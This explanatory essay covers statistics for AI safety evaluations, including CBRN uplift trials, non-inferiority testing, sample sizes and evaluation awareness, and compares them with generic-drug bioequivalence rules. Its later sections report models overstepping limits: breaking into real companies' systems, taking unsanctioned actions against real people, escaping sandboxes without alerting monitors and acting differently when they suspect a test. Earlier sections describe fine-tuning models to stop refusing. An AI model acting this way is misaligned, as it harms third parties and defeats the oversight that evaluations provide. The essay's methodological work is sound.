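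Amazon's trial, the largest of these, tested only written attack plans. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited 527 people with limited training for tests covering four kinds of weapon. In the biology test, 45 people wrote plans without the model and revised them with it the next day, 45 never had it, and 49 had it from the start. Experts scored the plans without knowing which involved AI. The researchers counted uplift as material only if scores for both new and revised plans rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10 percent of the scale. They found material uplift for radiological weapons but not for biological ones.

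The 10 percent rule makes the biological result weaker than it sounds. The rule requires a rise of ten percentage points, so a model that raised the novice's chances from 1 percent to 10 would fall just short. In biology, the lowest of the experts' average ratings was a 2.6 percent chance of mass casualties from AI-assisted plans. Even if the model had accounted for all of that chance, the rise would have been only 2.6 points, too small to meet the threshold.

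### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

A trial with people takes months, and a developer can't recall open weights if the trial finds the model dangerous. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous a hostile user could make the larger one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reasoned that tests of the model as released would miss the main danger, since anyone who downloads it can train it further. They therefore trained it as a hostile user might, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

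The researchers imagined an attacker with expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it on specialist problems and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking-competition puzzles.

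The closed comparison model was o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both fields. The open models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Some of the biology tests came from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk.

| Compared with | Result for the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| o3, biology | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the others; about equal on average on SecureBio's tests |
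| o3, cybersecurity | Better on none of the tests; every model scored zero on simulated networks unless it had hints |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, biology | Slightly better at finding errors in laboratory protocols; about 3 to 5 points better on SecureBio's tests |
| Kimi K2, biology | About equal on a test of tacit knowledge |
| All three open models, biology | No clear difference on long-form questions about biological threats; clearly better on a new troubleshooting test |

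OpenAI used these results to answer two questions before the release, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to High capability. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not brought the model to that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most tests, and went ahead with the release.

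The first question is about an absolute threshold, but the answer relied heavily on a comparison with o3, so it is only as reliable as OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3. The answer to the second depends on which version of gpt-oss is compared. The claim that another open model was at or near its level refers to gpt-oss before malicious fine-tuning and without a browser. After the extra training, it was generally the most capable open model in the biology tests. In cybersecurity, the researchers compared it only with o3, so they did not directly measure what gpt-oss added to what open models could already do.

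Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same training as the fine-tuned gpt-oss, which probably exaggerated its lead. For a release decision, overestimating the added risk is safer than underestimating it. They judged the marginal risk small but warned that their results were noisy. They also warned that developers should consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could reach High capability even if no single release made a clear jump.

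### From a test score to a risk

Most release decisions rely on test scores like these, and the scores can mislead even when the tests are good. According to METR (2026), o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But participants in the Active Site trial who could use o3 completed the core tasks no more often than the control group. If test scores overstated every model's practical help by the same amount, the error would cancel when models are compared. It won't cancel if one developer has trained its model on similar questions and another hasn't.

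Scores also depend on how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. On one set of questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero as released because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it beat the human experts' score of about 20 percent. Reflection AI counts a refusal as a wrong answer in three of its biology tests. This makes a model that refuses look less capable, although anyone who downloads it may be able to train the refusals away. People using a model can also score lower than the model does alone. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI scored 25 percent on one molecular biology test, while the best model alone scored 49 percent. Uplift may therefore rise between model releases as people learn to use the tools.

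A test stops separating models once it becomes too easy or too hard for them. Two models that both score 98 percent may differ a great deal on problems the test doesn't contain. The simulated networks in the gpt-oss study were too hard, so the scores of zero for both gpt-oss and o3 were not evidence that the models were equally dangerous. Expert-level performance can also stop being a useful warning sign. On the version of the molecular biology test that Reflection AI used, Beam scored 48.5 percent and came eighth of 13 open models, which supports the claim that it adds little risk. But all 13 models scored above 33 percent, which is enough to beat the median expert.

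Test scores also don't measure how many people will attempt an attack. Amazon gave its participants a profile of an imaginary attacker to play, but no trial can measure how many real people share that attacker's motive. For open models, Concordia AI and Z.AI point out that a lack of skill may stop few people with that motive, since one capable group can remove the safeguards and publish a version that anyone can run. Reflection AI says that Beam needs a quarter to a third of the computing power that many models of its class need to run. The lower running cost could attract more attackers even if Beam's test scores matched those of the model it replaced.

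## Testing whether a new model is no worse than the old one

Two models rarely get exactly the same score on a safety test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's election-integrity results as "slightly lower than Claude Opus 5 but within the margin of error". The margin of error is the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of prompts. A gap smaller than that may be due to chance, but the true gap may also be larger than the measured one. To claim that the new model is no worse, a developer has to rule out that larger gap, which an ordinary significance test doesn't do.

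### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

In a significance test, we assume the two models are equally safe and reject that assumption only if the data would then be surprising. Suppose the old model fails on 1 of 50 prompts and the new model on 4 of 50. Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.36. Two equally safe models would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time, so the difference isn't significant. Yet the new model failed four times as often, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase in failure rate runs from roughly −2.5 to 14.5 percentage points.

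The same thing can happen with real data. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 75 harmful prompts in English and five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and five in Tagalog. A two-sided Fisher test on those two languages gives a p-value of 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A tester who stopped there could have reported no significant difference, but the comparison was too small to settle the matter. For all five other languages together, with 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts, the paper's one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.0013.

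Counting "no significant difference" as a pass would therefore reward small tests. It would also reward careless scoring, because random mistakes make it harder to tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the developer. It starts from the assumption that the new model is unacceptably worse, and the developer must collect enough data to reject that. If p_new and p_old are the two models' true failure rates, d = p_new − p_old is the increase and δ is the margin, the two hypotheses are

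H₀: d ≥ δ (the new model is worse by at least the margin)

H₁: d < δ (any increase is smaller than the margin)

*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets up the test this way to compare a candidate prediction model with a reference model. Its inequalities are reversed because it measures performance, where higher is better.

The developer fixes δ first, then runs n trials on each model and calculates the measured increase, d̂. The standard error of d̂, which describes how much it would vary if the developer repeated the whole experiment, is

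SE = √[p_new(1 − p_new)/n + p_old(1 − p_old)/n]

with the measured rates standing in for the true ones. The upper confidence bound is U = d̂ + 1.96 × SE, and the new model passes if U < δ. The factor 1.96 sets the one-sided error at 2.5 percent, so a model that is worse by exactly the margin has a 1 in 40 chance of passing. U is also the upper end of the familiar 95 percent interval, which makes it easy to compare the two kinds of test. In these invented results, the margin is one percentage point.

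| Measured increase (points) | 95 percent interval | Significance test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 to 0.7 | No significant difference | Pass |
| 0.5 | −0.6 to 1.6 | No significant difference | Fail |
| 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | Significantly worse | Pass |
| 1.8 | 1.2 to 2.4 | Significantly worse | Fail |

The model in the second row may be acceptable, but its developer hasn't shown that it is, and might be able to with more trials. In the third row, the new model passes even though it is demonstrably worse than the old one, because the one-point margin allows it to be slightly worse. If that result is unacceptable, the margin should have been smaller.

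YHEC (2021), a health-economics consultancy, defines an equivalence trial as one that has to show the new treatment is neither worse nor better than the existing one by more than an unimportant amount. Regulators want limits in both directions for generic drugs, since too much of a drug in the blood can be as harmful as too little. A safety comparison needs only a limit on how much worse the new model can be.

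### Where the margin comes from

In drug trials, the old drug's record partly justifies the margin. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) covers trials that compare a new drug with an existing one, often because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. It distinguishes two margins. M1 is the whole effect that the old drug presumably has in the new trial. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of that effect, and it can't exceed M1.

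Suppose earlier placebo trials show that the old drug prevents between 6 and 10 strokes per 100 patients. The cautious choice for M1 is 6 percentage points, because a new drug that is 6 points worse than the old one might be no better than a placebo. M2 has to be smaller, and heart and stroke trials often set it at half of M1, which here would be 3 points.

The earlier trials determine M1, but not how much of the benefit patients should be willing to give up. Drug companies complained that the FDA's 2010 draft defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", according to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, and the final version offered no new definition.

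For an AI model, M1 corresponds to the amount of misbehaviour that the old model's safety measures prevent. If a version without safety training misbehaves in 40 percent of scenarios and the finished model in 3 percent, M1 is 37 points. A margin of half that, 18.5 points, would let through a new model that misbehaves in more than a fifth of scenarios. M1 therefore rules out only absurd margins, and M2 has to be set by judging how much extra harm is tolerable, which brings back the absolute limit, L.

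Using the old drug's record to interpret the new trial requires two assumptions, and both have counterparts for AI. The first is assay sensitivity, the trial's ability to detect a difference if there is one. Rho, a research contractor, describes it as the assumption that if the trial had included a placebo group, the old drug would have beaten the placebo by at least M1. If half the patients never take their pills, a good drug and a useless one will look alike, and the useless one may be judged no worse.

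A safety evaluation lacks this sensitivity if its prompts are so crude that every model refuses them, or if the scoring misses failures. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, warns that its monitor for cheating may miss some cases, so its figures are lower bounds. Missed failures also shrink the measured difference between two models. If the true failure rates are 2 and 3.2 percent and a monitor catches 80 percent of failures, the measured rates are 1.6 and 2.56 percent. The true increase of 1.2 percentage points is measured as 0.96, so with enough trials the new model would pass a one-point margin it should fail.

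AI developers can check whether a test detects differences in safety by also running it on a version of the model without safety training. This version acts as a placebo group, which drug researchers often can't include because leaving patients untreated could harm them. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) proposes a check of this kind for safety scores in languages and fields that have no established benchmark. A usable score should respond to a known difference in safety, and it should vary mainly with the model under test, not with the AI systems that question and grade it. If the version without safety training does as well as the finished model, a tie between the old and new models isn't evidence that the new one is as safe.

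The second assumption, constancy, is that past evidence about the old drug still holds. Bacteria may have become resistant to an antibiotic that worked well in 1990, in which case a new drug can match it today and still do little for patients. Safeguards also become less effective as attackers share methods for getting past them. If the old model's filters blocked 95 percent of attacks when it was approved but block only 60 percent now, a new model that also blocks 60 percent will pass. It is no worse than the old model is today, but it blocks far fewer attacks than the old model did when it was approved.

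### How many trials the test needs

A developer whose new model really is as safe as the old one would like a good chance of proving it. Let both models have the same failure rate, p, and let the developer run n independent trials on each. The standard error of the measured difference is then

SE = √[2p(1 − p)/n]

The new model passes if d̂ is below δ − 1.96 × SE. When there is no true difference, d̂ comes out below 0.84 × SE in 80 percent of experiments. For 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of passing, δ − 1.96 × SE must therefore be at least 0.84 × SE, which makes δ at least 2.80 times the standard error. Solving for n gives

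n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p)/δ²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80, before rounding. With a failure rate of 2 percent and a margin of one percentage point, n = 7.85 × 0.0392/0.0001, or about 3,080 trials per model. Because the margin enters as a square, a margin ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many trials. At 0.1 percentage points, the developer needs about 308,000 per model.

These figures assume the models are exactly equally safe. If the new model is actually half a point safer, about 1,200 trials are enough for the one-point margin. If it is half a point less safe, which is still within the margin, the developer needs about 13,800 trials.

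A fixed margin of one point makes no sense for rare failures, since it would let a one-in-a-million failure become a one-in-a-hundred failure. Suppose instead that the margin is half the old failure rate:

| Failure rate of both models | Trials per model | Expected failures per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 3,080 | 62 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 62,700 | 63 |
| 1 in 1 million | 62.8 million | 63 |

As failures get rarer, the developer needs more trials but has to observe almost the same number of failures. If f is the margin as a fraction of the failure rate, that number is about 15.7/f² for each model. With the 20 percent margin used earlier, it is about 390. A 50 percent margin would reduce it to about 63, which is still more than any developer could collect if the failures are catastrophes.

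Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, after Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during badly configured tests. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. That is a rate of about one in 120 million, although most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity for such a break-in. Under the formula, ruling out even a doubling of that rate would require nearly 1.9 billion transcripts from each model.

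A developer that sees no failures can still put an upper limit on how much the failure rate has increased. If the new model completes n independent trials without failing, its failure rate is below about 3.7/n with 97.5 percent confidence, and the increase over the old model can't be larger than the new model's failure rate. About 3.7 million trials without a failure would therefore satisfy a margin of one in a million. This calculation doesn't use the old model's results, so it is an absolute demonstration for that type of failure, and the comparison doesn't reduce the testing needed.

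In practice, the developer can instead test for something less serious that happens more often, or set up situations that invite it. The developer then has to argue that a model that does no worse on these tests will also do no worse when the stakes are catastrophic, which the tests cannot establish however large the sample.

### What Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 support

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic compared it with other models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other systems. It counted the scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5 in 39 percent.

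The comparison with Mythos 5 barely depends on the sample size. Even with only 100 independent scenarios per model, the 95 percent interval for the improvement would run from about 26 to 46 points. The comparison with Opus 5.5 depends on it heavily:

| Scenarios per model | Interval for Mythos 5.2 minus Opus 5.5 (points) | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | −3.0 to 2.6 | Fail |
| 1,000 | −1.7 to 1.3 | Fail |
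| 3,000 | −1.1 to 0.7 | Pass |
| 10,000 | −0.7 to 0.3 | Pass |

Mythos 5.2 would pass the sandbox test with about 1,650 or more scenarios per model and fail with fewer. To show that it is no worse at all, with a margin of zero, Anthropic would need almost 60,000. Its main behavioural audit of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had 2,300 sessions covering about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, a set of online notes on that model's system card. If the sandbox test had 2,300 independent sessions per model, the upper bound would be 0.8 points and Mythos 5.2 would pass, but with 1,150 the bound would be 1.2 points and it would fail. The percentages alone therefore support a claim of large improvement over Mythos 5, but not a ranking of Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

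Mythos 5's score also shows that the test can detect a model that reaches outside its sandbox, which is some evidence of assay sensitivity. As a reference model, though, Mythos 5 sets a very low bar. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise. That is 21 percent, with an interval from about 11 to 35 percent.

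### Prompts that resemble each other

The gap between 2,300 and 1,150 matters because the formula assumes independent trials. Developers often build a large test set by rewording or translating a few harmful requests. A model that complies with one version will probably comply with others, so each extra version adds less information than a new request would.

With m versions of each request and a correlation of ρ between their results, n prompts are worth only

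n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Suppose a developer reaches the required 3,080 prompts by writing 154 requests and making 20 versions of each, and that ρ is 0.3. The test set is worth about 460 independent prompts. For two equally safe models, the upper bound is then typically 1.8 points instead of 0.7, well over the one-point margin.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, deals with this by resampling the original requests at random, keeping all the prompts derived from each request together. It recalculates the failure rate for each of 2,000 resamples. The resulting intervals are about 1.5 to 4 points wide for averages across languages, and wider for English alone, which had at most 200 original requests. The Llama test in six languages did not correct for this. Its 375 prompts were the same 75 in five languages, so the p-value of 0.0013 overstates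 the evidence.

Correlation between the two models' failures can let the developer test with fewer prompts. If both models answer the same prompts, they tend to fail on the same hard ones, and those shared failures cancel out of the difference between their failure rates. When two models each fail on 2 percent of prompts and share half their failures, a paired test needs about 1,570 prompts instead of 3,080.

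### Many results and movable margins

A safety evaluation produces dozens of results, and they rarely all improve or all decline. Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. It also gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often, mainly because of questions about illegal drugs. Averaging all the results could hide a serious decline behind several small improvements.

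Requiring a pass on every result protects against that, but it also fails many models that are no worse than the old one. With 20 independent tests at 80 percent power each, a new model that is exactly as safe as the old one passes all of them about 1 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent would take about 7,100 trials per test instead of 3,080. The opposite policy, letting the developer choose which results to present, is far too lenient. A model that is worse by the full margin on all 20 tests would still have a 40 percent chance of passing at least one. A standard has to name the hazards that count, and set a margin for each, before anyone runs the tests.

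The test also has to define in advance what counts as a trial, because otherwise the developer could choose whichever definition lets the new model pass. In one UK AISI experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that in the weakest sandbox Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, against less than 15 percent for earlier models. That figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64 percent of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs there. The higher figure is better for judging what the model can do once it tries, and the lower one for judging what it does when asked.

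The margin is the easiest part of the test to manipulate. A developer who gets an upper bound of 1.3 points can then announce a margin of 1.5 and pass. In the 1990s, antibiotic trials submitted to the FDA commonly used margins that depended on the trial's own results. If the better drug cured 70 to 79 percent of patients, the margin was 20 points, and it was smaller at higher cure rates. Running a trial badly could therefore widen the margin by lowering the cure rate in both groups.

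In Anthropic's biological tests, graders estimated that experts without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce work done with it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached its threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic didn't say what higher number would have changed it. Without that number, an outsider can't tell whether any result would have led to a different decision.

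### Models that recognise tests

More trials reduce sampling error, but they don't correct the bias that arises if the new model is better at recognising tests. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10 percent of real situations and never when they recognise a test. The old model recognises 60 percent of tests, so its measured rate is 4 percent. The new model recognises 80 percent, so its measured rate is 2 percent. The new model looks twice as safe even though both misbehave equally often in real situations, and with enough trials it passes even with a margin of zero.

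UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reported that in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs. Anthropic had also found that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and said this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A few months earlier, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had listed as one of its limitations that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

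A model can recognize that it may be in a test without changing its behavior. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where this recognition affected a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the tools found such cases in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. It criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on Mythos 5.2's behavior.

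That estimate matters because it could change which model appears to misbehave less. If the audit percentages also apply to the sandbox test, and a model never misbehaves when recognition shapes its choice, then Mythos 5.2's 3.1 percent comes entirely from the 57 percent of scenarios where recognition plays no part. Its rate in those scenarios would be roughly 5.4 percent. The same calculation gives 5.2 percent for Opus 5.5, which reverses the order of the two models. Both assumptions are crude, but even a small bias of this kind is enough to erase a difference of 0.2 points.

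The improvement over Mythos 5 is much better supported. If Mythos 5.2 had the same underlying tendencies as Mythos 5, and recognition suppressed 43 percent of its failures, its measured rate would have fallen from 39 percent to about 22 percent, not to 3.1 percent. Recognition would have to suppress 92 percent of failures to explain the whole drop. UK AISI's figure of 96 percent leaves this possible, but only if almost every suspicion changed what the model did.

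XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested after the hacking exercise, but that they disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated.

A model that thinks it is being tested may also behave worse, because it believes the harm isn't real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault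 even when a model claims to be in a simulation. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test deserves less trust, since it may stop when the model no longer suspects one.

A developer could compare the models only on runs where neither recognised the test, but those runs may be unusual in other ways, such as being shorter or simpler. Records of ordinary use would avoid some of the problem. In Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1, one group of unwanted actions appeared in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. At a rate of 0.01 percent, with a margin of half that, the formula gives a sample of about 630,000 completions from each model, which is feasible for a widely used product. But the new model would have to be in use before its completions could be collected, and its users might give it different work from what the old model was given.

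## Generic drugs and biosimilars: comparison that works

*Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs* (Davit, Nwakama et al., 2009) reports that generics made up 69 percent of US prescriptions in 2008 but only 16 percent of the money spent on prescriptions. Since 1984, a company that copies a drug has been able to rely on the FDA's earlier finding that the original is safe and effective, so it has to show only that its copy is close enough to the original.

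A generic drug must contain the same active ingredient as the original, in the same amount and the same form, such as a tablet. It must also be bioequivalent, which means that the ingredient reaches the bloodstream at the same rate and to the same extent. If the ingredient works once it is in the blood, any tablet that puts the same amount there at the same speed should work equally well. A small study of blood levels can therefore replace a large trial of whether patients get better.

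### How a bioequivalence study works

Most studies enrol 24 to 36 people, usually healthy volunteers. In the standard crossover design, each person takes a single dose of one product, waits for the drug to leave the body, and then takes the other. Researchers draw blood at intervals after each dose and calculate the peak concentration (Cmax) and the area under the curve of concentration against time (AUC), which reflects the total amount of drug the body absorbed.

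The crossover removes most of the differences between people. AUC depends on four things:

AUC = (F × D) / (V × k)

F is the fraction of the drug absorbed, D the dose, V the volume of the body through which the drug spreads, and k the rate at which the body eliminates it. V and k vary a lot from one person to the next, but each volunteer takes both products at the same dose, so D, V and k all cancel:

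AUC(generic) / AUC(original) = F(generic) / F(original)

The number of attempts, N, cancels out of a comparison between AI models in the same way. The cancellation is more reliable for drugs because the same body processes both tablets, whereas a new AI model may attract different attackers.

Statisticians average the ratios on a logarithmic scale and calculate a 90 percent confidence interval. The generic passes if the whole interval lies between 80 and 125 percent for both Cmax and AUC. The lower limit is 80 percent because the FDA's medical experts judged that, for most drugs, a 20 percent difference in blood concentration has no clinical significance. The upper limit applies the same rule in the other direction. The original must deliver at least 80 percent as much as the generic, so the ratio of generic to original can be at most 1/0.8, or 125 percent. This is in effect two non-inferiority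 tests, each with a 5 percent chance of passing a generic whose true ratio is exactly at the limit.

Two hypothetical generics are each tested on 24 volunteers. Both have an average AUC (total exposure to the drug) that is 90 percent of the original's, but the second drug's absorption varies more from one dose to the next.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio | 90% | 90% |
| Standard error of the log ratio | 0.043 | 0.085 |
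| 90 percent interval | 83.6% to 96.9% | 77.8% to 104.1% |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

With 24 volunteers, the interval extends 1.717 standard errors on either side of the log ratio, so drug A's lower limit is exp(ln 0.9 − 1.717 × 0.043), or 83.6 percent. With 36 volunteers and the same average and variability, drug B would have passed, because its interval would have started just above 80 percent.

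An ordinary significance test would reverse both results. Drug A would count as significantly different from its original because its interval excludes 100 percent, and drug B would not because its interval includes it. The FDA used such a test in the early years of its generics programme. It rejected precise studies of nearly identical products and passed noisy studies of products that differed widely. The FDA then added a requirement that the study have 80 percent power to detect a difference. That made some highly variable drugs impossible to approve however close they were to the original, and the FDA eventually adopted the present method.

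A generic tablet must contain the same amount of the active ingredient as the original. The 20 percent figure, which many people believe is how much weaker a generic may be, refers to concentrations in the blood. The whole confidence interval, not just the average, must fall within the limits. A generic that truly delivered 20 percent less than the original would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing. Davit and colleagues cite an estimate that products whose averages differ by more than 12 or 13 percent are unlikely to pass.

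### How close generics are in practice

Davit and colleagues, all FDA employees, collected 2,070 studies used to approve generic tablets and capsules from 1996 to 2007. On average, the generic differed from the original by 4.35 percent in Cmax and 3.56 percent in AUC. (Elsewhere the paper gives 4.57 and 3.23 percent, which fit its separate averages for ordinary and slow-release products better.) AUC differed by less than 10 percent in nearly 98 percent of the studies. The differences went in both directions, and the average ratio of generic to original was 1.00.

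These figures describe only studies that passed. During those years, companies did not have to submit failed studies, so a company could in principle repeat a study until it passed. If a generic has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, 20 attempts give it a 64 percent chance of passing at least once. One company found that its cyclosporine solution, which transplant patients take to prevent rejection, matched the original when mixed with water but not with apple juice. It told the FDA two years after approval. In 2009 the FDA began requiring companies to submit every bioequivalence study of the product they want to sell.

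Blood levels are also only a substitute for the outcomes patients care about. Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed 47 studies of heart and circulation drugs in 2008, and Davit and colleagues cite the review as evidence that generics and originals perform alike on nearly all clinical outcomes. Generics and originals had equivalent results in all the studies of statins and beta-blockers, but in only 71 percent of the studies of calcium channel blockers. *Bioequivalence* (2010) describes an earlier literature search that found essentially no evidence of bioequivalent products failing to work.

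The evidence is less reassuring for some drugs. After 975 Israeli patients switched to a generic form of the blood thinner warfarin, some needed higher doses, although two smaller studies of other warfarin switches found no such problem. *Optimization of the Use of Generic Medications in Oncology* (2025) cites studies linking generic imatinib, a leukaemia drug, to more treatment failures and side effects. It also cites tests that found too little active ingredient in some generic docetaxel, which treats solid tumours. The docetaxel result suggests poor manufacturing, which a bioequivalence study of one good batch can't rule out.

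### The bupropion failure

The best-documented failure involved bupropion, an antidepressant sold as Wellbutrin. In December 2006, the FDA approved Budeprion XL 300 mg, a once-a-day generic made by Impax and sold by Teva. Nobody had tested the 300 mg tablet in volunteers. Impax had compared the 150 mg tablets instead because high doses of bupropion can cause seizures, and the FDA's guidance at the time allowed the result to apply to both strengths.

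In the first half of 2007, the FDA received 85 reports of problems after patients switched from Wellbutrin XL 300 mg to the generic, 78 of them describing a loss of antidepressant effect. More than half of the patients who switched back said they improved. The FDA's *Review of Therapeutic Equivalence*, published in April 2008, still concluded that the two products were equivalent. It argued that depression returns in about 5 to 8 percent of patients within a month even when they stay on an effective drug. At that rate, if 10,000 people switched in a month, 500 to 800 would relapse even if the generic worked equally well.

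By that arithmetic, 78 complaints were weak evidence against the generic. But this doesn't show that the generic worked, since a bad tablet would also have produced complaints, and the reports came with no comparison group. The 150 mg study also gave some reason for concern. Without food, the generic's peak concentration was 89 percent of the original's, with an interval from 80.3 to 98.2 percent, so it passed the 80 percent minimum by 0.3 points. Its concentration also peaked after two to three hours, compared with five to six for the original. The FDA sets no limit on the time to peak, and the reviewers judged the difference clinically unimportant.

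The FDA asked Impax and Teva to test the 300 mg tablet on patients who had complained, but the companies could not recruit enough of them. In 2010 the agency decided to sponsor its own study, in 24 healthy volunteers. The results, in August 2012, showed that the tablet failed to release bupropion at the same rate and to the same extent as Wellbutrin. Impax asked the FDA to withdraw the approval, almost six years after the tablet reached the market. The FDA's *Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release 300 mg Bioequivalence Studies* (2013) reports that the makers of the four other generics then tested their 300 mg tablets, and that all but Watson's passed. Watson agreed to withdraw its tablet.

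Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, later conceded that the agency's conservative approach had not led to the right conclusion "in a timely manner", as Pink Sheet's *FDA Generics Research Forges Ahead After Agency's Bupropion Mea Culpa* reports. Years of complaints had not settled the question, but a comparison in 24 people did once somebody tested the right tablet. The mistake was to assume that the result for one strength applied to another. The large review by Davit and colleagues could not have exposed this mistake, because the product's passing study at 150 mg would have counted among the 2,070 successes.

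### Why generics are not compared with each other

A company can't normally use an existing generic as the basis for a new one. Its application to sell a generic, called an ANDA, has to name a reference listed drug, which is the approved product that the company wants to copy. According to the FDA's *Referencing Approved Drug Products in ANDA Submissions* (2020), the agency generally designates only products that it approved on evidence of safety and effectiveness, and a generic has no such evidence of its own.

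The rule also stops small differences from adding up. Suppose five generics in a row each delivered 5 percent less of the drug than the one before. Each could pass a comparison with its immediate predecessor, but the fifth would deliver only 77 percent as much as the original and would almost certainly fail a direct comparison with it.

As a practical exception, if the original is no longer on sale, the FDA may choose a generic as the reference standard, the physical product that volunteers take in the study. The original remains the reference listed drug unless it left the market because it was unsafe or ineffective, in which case the FDA accepts no more generics based on it.

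An original drug may itself have been approved on the basis of a comparison. The FDA approved Wellbutrin XL in 2003 without new trials of effectiveness, because one dose a day produced blood levels similar to those from three doses of the older tablet, approved in 1985. Two comparisons and one extrapolation therefore linked Budeprion XL 300 mg to the first Wellbutrin tablet, and the reasoning failed at the extrapolation, which had not been tested.

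Two generics can differ more from each other than either does from the original. In theory, one could average just over 80 percent of the original and another just under 125 percent, so a patient who switched from the first to the second would get about 56 percent more of the drug. Real differences are much smaller. *Investigation into the interchangeability of generic formulations using immunosuppressants*, a Dutch study, examined 120 bioequivalence studies of nine drugs. The generics differed from their originals by an average of 4.5 percent in AUC and 5.1 percent in Cmax. If two generics each differed from the original by 4.5 percent in opposite directions, they would differ from each other by about 9 percent.

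Some pairs are further apart. In one study of atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, the interval for AUC ran from 112.2 to 121.5 percent, so the generic was about 17 percent above the original. In another atorvastatin study, the upper end of the interval was 99 percent. Based on these intervals, the first generic probably delivers about a fifth more of the drug than the second, although both legitimately passed. A difference of that size should matter little for a cholesterol drug, but could matter for a drug whose effective dose is close to its toxic dose.

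### Biosimilars

Manufacturers can copy small molecules such as bupropion exactly. Biological drugs such as antibodies are large proteins that living cells produce, and a competitor's cells will fold them or attach sugars to them slightly differently. A biosimilar therefore closely matches the original biological drug but is not identical to it, so the argument from "same ingredient, same blood level" does not fully apply.

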